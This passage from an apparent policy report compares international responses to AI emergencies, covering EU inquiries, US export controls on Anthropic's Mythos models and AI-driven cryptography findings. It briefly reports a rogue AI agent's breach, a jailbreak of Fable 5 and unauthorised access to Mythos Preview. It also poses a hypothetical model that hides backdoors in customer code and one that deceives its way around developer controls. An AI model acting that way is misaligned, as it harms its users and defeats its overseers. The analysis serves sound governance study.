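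Anthropic's list of those it informed includes its testing partner, the three organisations and the team behind a public software registry, but no government. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By 7 September it also had an incident report from OpenAI about the German website, though the report's date isn't public.

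The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

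By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's announcement. That may be a normal pace for a regulator deciding whether a company broke the law, especially one whose powers began only in August, but it would be far too slow for warning other countries. The Commission has no procedure that separates the two tasks.

### Proposals for an emergency playbook

Jon Truby's article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, cited earlier, proposes adding such a procedure. A reworked version in Global Biz Outlook, *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, describes how it would work. Countries would agree on a definition of an AI emergency, a list of triggers and a severity scale. A named global coordinator could call together governments, technical experts, police and disaster specialists at short notice. Each country would have a 24-hour AI contact point, and reporting systems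 would pass on essential facts within minutes.

Under the plan, governments would also prepare for normal communications to fail by registering trusted senders, writing alert messages in advance and keeping radio as a fallback. They could slow down risky AI services or switch power and transport systems to manual control. The plan would not create a new agency. The UN would oversee the arrangement, partly to give countries without advanced AI companies a say.

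The definition includes events in which AI involvement is only suspected. This would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because for several days the victim knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which company's. It would also include cases like the ricin plot, which Gomez and colleagues discard. The drawback would be more false alarms, which the IHR's four questions also produce.

The nuclear precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It requires a government to notify other countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if a release of radiation could affect them. Truby's coordinator would have a similar role and could call people together but not order a shutdown. The playbook therefore fits the alarm pattern, because governments and companies would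 still have to slow or stop the AI services.

Chatham House is less confident that states will agree on anything before a crisis. It recommends that existing organisations prepare protocols they can activate under their own mandates, without waiting for a treaty. Its main example is the Financial Stability Board, which was created after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulators. The board already has crisis arrangements and could extend them to a market shock caused by AI.

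This is the most practical of the proposals, but it works better for finance than for other areas. Financial regulators already supervise the banks that such a shock would hit, so they could get information and act on it. The UN technology office has no comparable power over AI developers. Chatham House proposes using the national AI institutes instead, since they already have agreements with some developers. Institutes in allied countries could form joint rapid-response teams, starting with countries that share intelligence. That might be quick, but it would probably exclude China.

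*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency framework of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI. Methods for prevention and warning were still being developed, and the paper proposes borrowing from the safety policies of AI companies abroad, under which developers test for dangerous capabilities before release and plan stricter safeguards for higher levels of risk.

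Similar tests in China and elsewhere would help governments understand each other's warnings. But this framework is domestic, so a warning may reach Beijing without reaching anyone else, as in January 2020.

### Would an IHR for AI depend on companies?

An international body that raised the alarm about AI would depend on developers for information, probably more than the WHO depends on governments. In an outbreak, doctors, laboratories and local officials all see part of the evidence. When an AI model is still in development, the company building it may hold nearly all the evidence. Gomez and colleagues think developers also have the least incentive to report, since they risk fines, lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

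The 2026 disclosures were somewhat better than that theory predicts. Both companies disclosed what had happened in considerable detail within a week of recognising it. But the known harm was limited, and Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI spoke. A company that had caused deaths, or believed that nobody else knew, would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. The evidence also excludes any companies that said nothing.

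A strict deadline would not solve this because, like the IHR's 24-hour limit, it would start only once somebody had recognised the incident. It would have done nothing about the Claude incidents between April and late July. A duty to review test records regularly would have helped more, because Anthropic needed only a day or two once it looked.

Outside sources can reduce reliance on the government or company where an emergency begins, as reports from other places did for the WHO during SARS. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. In an AI emergency, victims and security companies could raise the alarm, and Chatham House suggests that third parties watch for unusual behaviour in publicly available AI services. But the main model behind the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so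 monitoring publicly available services would have missed it.

Even the victim's report did not immediately lead to the source. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident only on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials. An international office might have matched the two companies' reports sooner, provided OpenAI had reported its unexplained security problems from early July.

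The home government could be a second obstacle. If companies reported only to Washington or Beijing, officials there could hold back details of a weakness that they wanted to fix first or use themselves. An international body would need states to grant it the right to question companies directly. The AI Office already questions American developers without going through Washington, because those developers want to sell in the EU. Most countries have too small a market to insist on the same.

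## What the United States did with access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

The EU's large market lets it question American AI companies, but did not get European banks and governments access to the Mythos model they most wanted to test in 2026. Anthropic decided who could use that model in April, and the US Commerce Department took over the decision in June.

### April: Anthropic picks its partners

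On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Such a model can help both defenders who want to repair flaws and attackers who want to use them to break in.

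Anthropic therefore kept the model off the market. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix their systems before other companies built similar models. It had talked to US officials about the model, but it chose the partners itself.

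Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of some of the largest Wall Street banks, along with Jerome Powell, to discuss the weaknesses the model had revealed. Finance ministers and central bankers then met in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos dominated their discussions. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) describes the war in the Middle East as the main concern and reports that Mythos "added a layer of dread". The officials had no plan for the model, and Christine Lagarde said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed.

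Large American banks were already testing the model while a senior executive at a big bank in Europe was still asking Anthropic to let them see it. No EU government had access when euro-area finance ministers prepared to discuss it with banking supervisors, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. A senior EU official said governments were hearing only rumours about what it could do. Michael Theurer, the chief banking supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted European governments to ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for the technology.

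Theurer correctly predicted where the decision would be made. The White House already opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them without affecting the government's use of the model. The National Security Agency was using Mythos at the time. Despite the restrictions, members of an online chat group got into the model through a contractor's systems by guessing its web address.

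On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries could join Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company had worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion.

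Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos at about the same time, after Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. But according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, an ENISA source said that access was not yet confirmed. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

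### June: eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Americans could in theory have kept their access, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

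Despite the shutdown, some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

Foreign governments fared worse. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. It also lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that lost access. This is misleading for ENISA, which in June lost only the prospect of access. A week earlier, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* had described an offer whose terms the two sides were still discussing.

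On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter.

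Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Foreign partners therefore still had to wait, although the order that had shut them out no longer applied.

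### Why did the government act?

The government gave national security as its reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries could get hold of the models' abilities. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With certain prompts, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

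Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. The company later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration code. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the controls could not have denied China that ability. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

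Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The government has published much less. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He had been asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the complaint, but said the government had assessed the risk itself.

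Two other explanations circulated. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had angered the White House by giving a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without permission. Others thought the government was taking revenge on Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had responded to that refusal by naming the company a supply chain risk. According to *Who pulls the plug*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic.

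The jailbreak best explains the timing. Lutnick imposed the controls three days after Fable 5 came out. He lifted them after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The South Korean story would explain why the order targeted foreigners, but not why the controls were lifted once the filter improved. The quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials more willing to use coercion. But they also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, which suggests they were worried about such models more generally.

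A jailbreak does not explain why the order applied only to foreigners, because it would work just as well for an American. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the most plausible explanation, which is that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and export controls apply to foreigners.

Anthropic's publicity had also made the order easier to justify. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually convince a government that it is one.

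### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that tells one company it needs a licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to cover every foreign person.

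The order also treated using a model over the internet as exporting it, though the department had told companies in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's drafters think the department has none now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not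 make access an export.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The controls ended a week later. Even if the customer was right about the law, suing did not keep the models running in the meantime, and foreign governments had no better way to do so.

### How it differed from a swap line

| | Fed swap lines | Project Glasswing, April | Export controls, June |
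|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A committee, with the foreign central bank's consent | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary |
| Time to take effect | Four days in March 2020 | None, since many partners had used the model for weeks | Hours |
| Who chose the final users | Foreign central banks | Anthropic | The Commerce Department, from 26 June |
| Criteria | Economic weight, sound policies, a real chance of helping | Importance of the organisation's software | Trusted US organisations, many in critical infrastructure |
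| Legal basis | Ordinary central banking powers | None needed | New and disputed |
| Options for those left out | Sell reserves, borrow elsewhere | Use weaker models, wait for repairs | Use weaker models, wait for repairs |

In June, Lutnick quickly withheld a resource, which is much easier than supplying one, as the Fed had done. He needed no agreement with a foreign partner, no contract and no test of whether the recipient could use the model safely. Kessler told Congress that State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve the letter. In October 2008, by contrast, Bernanke consulted two cabinet secretaries and then won a committee vote before the Fed lent to four emerging economies.

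Restoring access took much longer than cutting it off. American organisations waited two weeks for Mythos 5. ENISA had been offered access by the start of June but began testing only in September. The export controls caused some of that delay, but the European Commission and Anthropic had already been negotiating for months before the controls began. They were in roughly the same position as the Fed and the ECB in 2007, when both saw the use of a swap line but had not yet agreed on terms.

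Swap lines also leave more to foreign authorities than Mythos access did. The ECB chooses which banks get dollars from its swap line, but neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department let a foreign authority choose who got access to Mythos. The Bundesbank could not pick the German banks that most needed to test their systems, although it knew those banks far better than Anthropic or the Commerce Department did.

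Self-interest might have led the US government to share the models, as it had led the Fed to share dollars, because an attack that disables a large European bank would also hurt its American counterparties. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made that case at the G7 summit in June when she pointed out that American and European financial systems "are interconnected". But the government also had a legitimate reason for caution that the Fed never had. A swap line carries almost no security risk for the lender, whereas someone who stole a foreign bank's access to Mythos might use it to break into a power station.

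The Fed can refuse any draw on a swap line, much as Lutnick could remove a company from his list. But at the height of both financial crises, the Fed used its discretion to add lines and ease their terms. In June 2026, the rules on access to Mythos changed three times in under three weeks, each time by private letter. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undermines global safety and governance. Hospitals and banks that plan their defences around a tool need to know that their access will not change from week to week.

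### Froman's chokepoint

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was more critical. He argued that the United States had shown it controls a chokepoint it can open or close as it likes, as China does with magnets and Iran with the Strait of Hormuz. Other countries can build on American models and risk losing access at any time, or use weaker models, largely from China. Froman thinks they may well choose independence, even if it means weaker models, which could undermine Washington's aim of getting allies to rely on American technology.

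There is good evidence for the basic claim. The models became unavailable within hours, and a close ally could not get an exemption. IAPP's commentary disputes only the motive, noting that Americans lost access too, so the order does not look designed to cut off Europe. That is probably true, but a European bank that depends on the model has the same problem whatever the motive.

The comparison with the dollar shows a weakness in Froman's argument. Only the Fed can create dollars, and nobody expects that to change. But Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Control over any one model therefore does not last long, though it may not need to, because developers keep releasing better ones. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, approved partners already had its successor.

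### Did closing it protect other countries?

Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the G7 summit, said Washington feared that others could use the models "to attack them or attack us", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*. But he also called Washington's reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist".

Macron's first point deserves more weight than most European complaints gave it. If a hostile intelligence service had been able to use Fable 5 to find flaws in banks and power grids, France would have been as exposed as the United States. Switching the model off while engineers checked the jailbreak would then have protected French users, even though nobody had consulted them. On this view, cutting off everyone's access to a model can benefit a country, which is not true of access to dollars.

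The counterargument is that defenders also lost a tool, while attackers could keep using whatever others they had. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains, in describing the French position, that governments wanted the models to help protect energy, water, communications and health networks. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

The case for withholding access is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public, so anyone who learned a serious jailbreak could have used it. A pause of a few days to investigate was defensible, though the evidence made public since then suggests that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted organisations, so cutting them off took little away from attackers. The main danger with Mythos 5 was that somebody might steal a partner's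 access, as the chat group had done with Mythos Preview. Better security at the partners would have addressed that more directly than a ban based on nationality.

Countries without access still benefited from repairs to widely used software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after a single check with Mythos Preview, and those repairs help Firefox users everywhere. By the start of June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them presumably in software used worldwide. But shared repairs do not help with a bank's own decades-old systems, which somebody has to test from the inside. They also arrive slowly, because checking and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them.

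### What the FSB and the G7 did

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) mostly gathered information and issued warnings. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, had called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us" in April. In May, at his request, Anthropic agreed to brief FSB members on the flaws the model had found, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. The members include Chinese authorities, so the briefing was open to more countries than the model was. After a meeting on 1 June, the FSB warned that rushed or poorly made software fixes could make matters worse, as MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

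On 31 August, almost five months after Anthropic's announcement, Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 countries. He asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models as a priority, and banks to ensure they could recover from attacks. The FSB (2026) added that it was still considering what steps it could take. The FSB has no authority over AI developers and no model to share, so an earlier letter might not have achieved much more.

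The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the controls were in force. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks of AI further, and a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information. The leaders also discussed a more ambitious "trusted partners" scheme, which the statement does not mention. It would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models for defence, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron said he expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

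Such a scheme would resemble the Fed's list of swap partners, with Washington deciding who belongs on it. China would be outside the arrangement. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the other G7 members want to keep cooperating while spending heavily to reduce their dependence on the United States.

The United States had already created a domestic procedure through an executive order of 2 June. Developers can voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure. As he described it, allied governments have no formal role.

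Allies have instead obtained access case by case. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September but did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners on 1 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The UK's AI Security Institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American bodies could. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a growing protectionist trend among American developers. One missed test is weak evidence for a trend, especially since OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Anthropic reportedly made this decision itself, more than two months after the export controls had ended.

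On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, who can apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access.

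## Which pattern fits which kind of AI emergency

The US government could cut off access to Mythos 5 within hours because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled. In many AI emergencies, nobody would have that kind of control. The table compares four types of emergency.

| Kind of emergency | Who sees it first | Who can stop it | Who must act afterwards | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
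| A dangerous model on its developer's servers | The developer | The developer or its government | Anyone the model has already affected | Backstop |
| A dangerous model whose weights are copied or public | The developer, or whoever finds the files | Nobody | Governments, companies and hospitals everywhere | Alarm |
| A wave of software or cryptographic weaknesses | Usually a few developers | Nobody, though the finders can keep quiet for a while | Everyone who runs the affected systems | Mixture |
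| A market panic set off by AI systems | Anyone watching prices | Central banks, exchanges and the firms that run the systems | Banks and their supervisors | Mostly backstop |

### A dangerous model on its developer's servers

A hypothetical American company uses an unreleased model to write software for customers in 30 countries. An engineer notices that the model has been hiding back doors in its code that would let someone break in later. The company switches the model off the same day, but its customers then spend weeks searching their software for back doors.

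Detection would probably take up most of the time before the shutdown. The company has all the evidence but may not look at it, as with Anthropic's test records in the spring of 2026. Reporting to the person who can stop the model takes minutes, because that person works for the same company. Reporting to anyone else is less certain. Gomez and colleagues find that only one trigger in California's SB 53, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, applies without confirmed harm. The hidden back doors might qualify, but the report would go to a state office in California, not to the 30 countries.

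One company can make the decision alone, but a shutdown costs money and early signs are often ambiguous. The developer's government can also step in. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration has not explained why it keeps this quiet.

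Switching the model off protects all 30 countries immediately, without auctions or contracts. In that respect it works better than a swap line, but foreign governments have even less influence over the decision. A central bank can at least ask the Fed for dollars, whereas a government cannot ask anyone to stop a model it does not know about. The home government may also want to keep a dangerous model running if its own agencies find it useful.

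Foreign customers would still need the company's help after the shutdown. Only the company would have the records showing which code the model wrote, so it would have to share them quickly, including with customers who might sue.

### A dangerous model whose weights are copied or public

In a second hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. They post the files online on a Friday. By Monday, when the developer confirms that the files are genuine, several thousand people have downloaded them.

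The developer can switch off its own servers, but copies elsewhere will keep running. Websites can remove the files and cloud companies can refuse to run them, which matters because a large model needs expensive chips. These steps would hinder amateurs more than a foreign government or a well-funded group. Gomez and colleagues judge whether harm is irreversible by asking whether anyone can contain it, regain control, restore the affected systems and repair the effects on society. Once enough people have the weights, no one can contain the harm or regain control.

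Companies that make DNA to order would then have to screen their customers more strictly, laboratories would have to watch for unusual infections, and police would have to look for people trying to make the virus. No single institution controls all three groups, so this emergency follows the alarm pattern. Governments could fail to act on the warning, as many did in February 2020.

Raising this alarm is in one way harder than raising one about a disease, because a public warning would tell more people that the weights exist. The first warning might therefore have to go privately to governments and DNA suppliers. Governments may also hesitate to pay for precautions when nobody has fallen ill and perhaps nobody ever will.

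A theft and a deliberate release differ mainly in reporting. If a company publishes the weights, everyone knows about the model, and outside researchers can test it for dangers. After a theft, only the developer and the thieves may know about it. Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm. The theft in this example meets all three conditions, because the developer knows the weights are gone but not what the thieves are doing with them.

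### A wave of software or cryptographic weaknesses

The third kind of emergency starts with a discovery. Suppose a model finds a way to forge the digital signatures that hospital equipment uses to check that software updates are genuine. The model's developer privately tells the manufacturers, which need two months to prepare a fix. Nine thousand hospitals in 60 countries then have to install it, and some have no staff who know how.

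The weakness exists whether or not anyone finds it, so the developer cannot remove it by switching something off. The developer can only keep quiet while the manufacturers work on a repair, and hope that nobody else finds the weakness. At first, a few companies hold the knowledge that everyone needs, much as the Fed holds the dollars. Once the repair is ready, the developer can do little more, and thousands of hospitals have to install it.

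A real case of this kind became public in December 2026. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet and check each other's identity, relies on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. Engineers had already begun replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems, because a large quantum computer could solve some of the old ones. AI has given them a second reason to make the change quickly.

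According to VandeHei, private talks about AI and encryption had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

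The public learned of this in a confusing week:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical quantum attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography and cited private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies backed it. The same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
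- On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement to calm people down.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who felt the need to add, "People don't need to hoard food." Even specialists had struggled to tell how serious the threat was. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's published papers. Three days later, the companies explained that the private findings were unrelated to those papers.

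In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They mentioned no other government. Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, called for urgent action on the day of the American advisory, but it might have had private notice or just reacted quickly.

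Measured by the five parts of delay, reporting was quick if the companies' account is right. Nobody outside can check, because they are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret. The decision to warn the public took months. Delivery took no time, since the warning was public and the new cryptography already existed. Action by others will take years:

| Who | Target for moving to post-quantum cryptography |
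|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, earlier for critical systems |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, moved forward from 2035 earlier in 2026 |
| UK organisations | 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work |

The British date comes from KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* and did not change after the warning. The range of dates makes this case look more like the WHO's alarm than the Fed's lending. Each organisation has to find and replace its old cryptography, and no central body can do that for a hospital or a bank.

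The months of silence may have done harm. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If they later break the old encryption, they can read everything they have stored, including messages sent while the companies and the government were deciding what to disclose. But CircleID's *G7 Cyber Agencies Urge Immediate Post-Quantum Migration Planning* reported that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies had already urged organisations to speed up the transition. Organisations that followed this advice lost little by not hearing about the AI findings sooner.

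### Should the NSA slow the research?

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this publicly.

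Accounts of what the companies did differ slightly. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off since October, that Google's work had practically stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement did not announce a pause, and it defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release.

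The same Reuters report, also carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), describes permanent rules the NSA is considering. People doing this kind of sensitive work at AI companies would need security clearances. Commercial users would find it harder to get models to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the agency would see important findings first.

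Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about when they publish a dangerous discovery, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, so discouraging researchers from attacking it makes it weaker. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few AI companies. Fortune disclosed with the article that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

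The evidence so far supports her second argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third laboratory could probably do the same, and Chinese researchers do not need the NSA's permission. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) makes the same point in a headline quotation that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

The best argument for a pause is that it would leave less to steal. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. An attack that a company has not yet worked out cannot be stolen from it. A pause could also give more time for repairs if the American companies are well ahead, but they would need to be years ahead, because the repairs will take until 2030 or later in many places. A delay of a few months would mainly help those who are already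 close to finishing their repairs.

The case for restricting publication is therefore much stronger than the case for stopping the research. The NSA's proposed first look at findings has another drawback, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them and could be tempted to keep a weakness secret in order to use it. Other countries would then rely for warnings on an agency with a reason to withhold them, as they relied on Chinese officials in January 2020.

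### A market panic set off by AI systems

The last hypothetical case starts in the money markets. Several large American funds use AI agents, all built on the same model, to decide which banks to lend dollars to. One morning, the agents misread a news report about a German bank. Within an hour, they refuse to renew loans to dozens of European banks. Other lenders see the withdrawals, assume the funds know of a problem at the banks, and stop lending too.

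Detection takes minutes because the price of dollars rises at once. Finding the cause takes longer because each fund sees only its own agents. But the Fed can see that European banks are short of dollars without knowing the cause. The ECB can draw on its swap line and auction dollars to them, so this emergency would follow the backstop pattern in its original form.

However, the swap lines might be too slow. They took four days in March 2020, which was quick for a panic among people, but AI agents could withdraw their money before the ECB had scheduled an auction. The funds could switch the agents off faster than any central bank could lend, but that would not bring back the human lenders who had followed them. The two measures would work best together, because the shutdown would stop the agents' withdrawals and the swap lines would cover the remaining dollar shortage.

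Swap lines would also not help with some failures. If faulty AI systems stopped banks from making payments, banks could borrow dollars but not use them. If AI agents had bought bad assets for months, swap lines would not cover the losses. A country without a swap line would be no better off than India was in 2008.

There is little real evidence on such panics yet. Caputo and colleagues report that during the cryptography scare, Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. News about AI moved those prices, but AI systems may not have made the panicked trades, and the scare did not lead to a dollar shortage. Still, it suggests that a badly worded warning could turn an emergency of the third kind into one of the fourth. A finding about the encryption that banks use would put more than cryptocurrencies at risk.

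### Control by one state and a few companies

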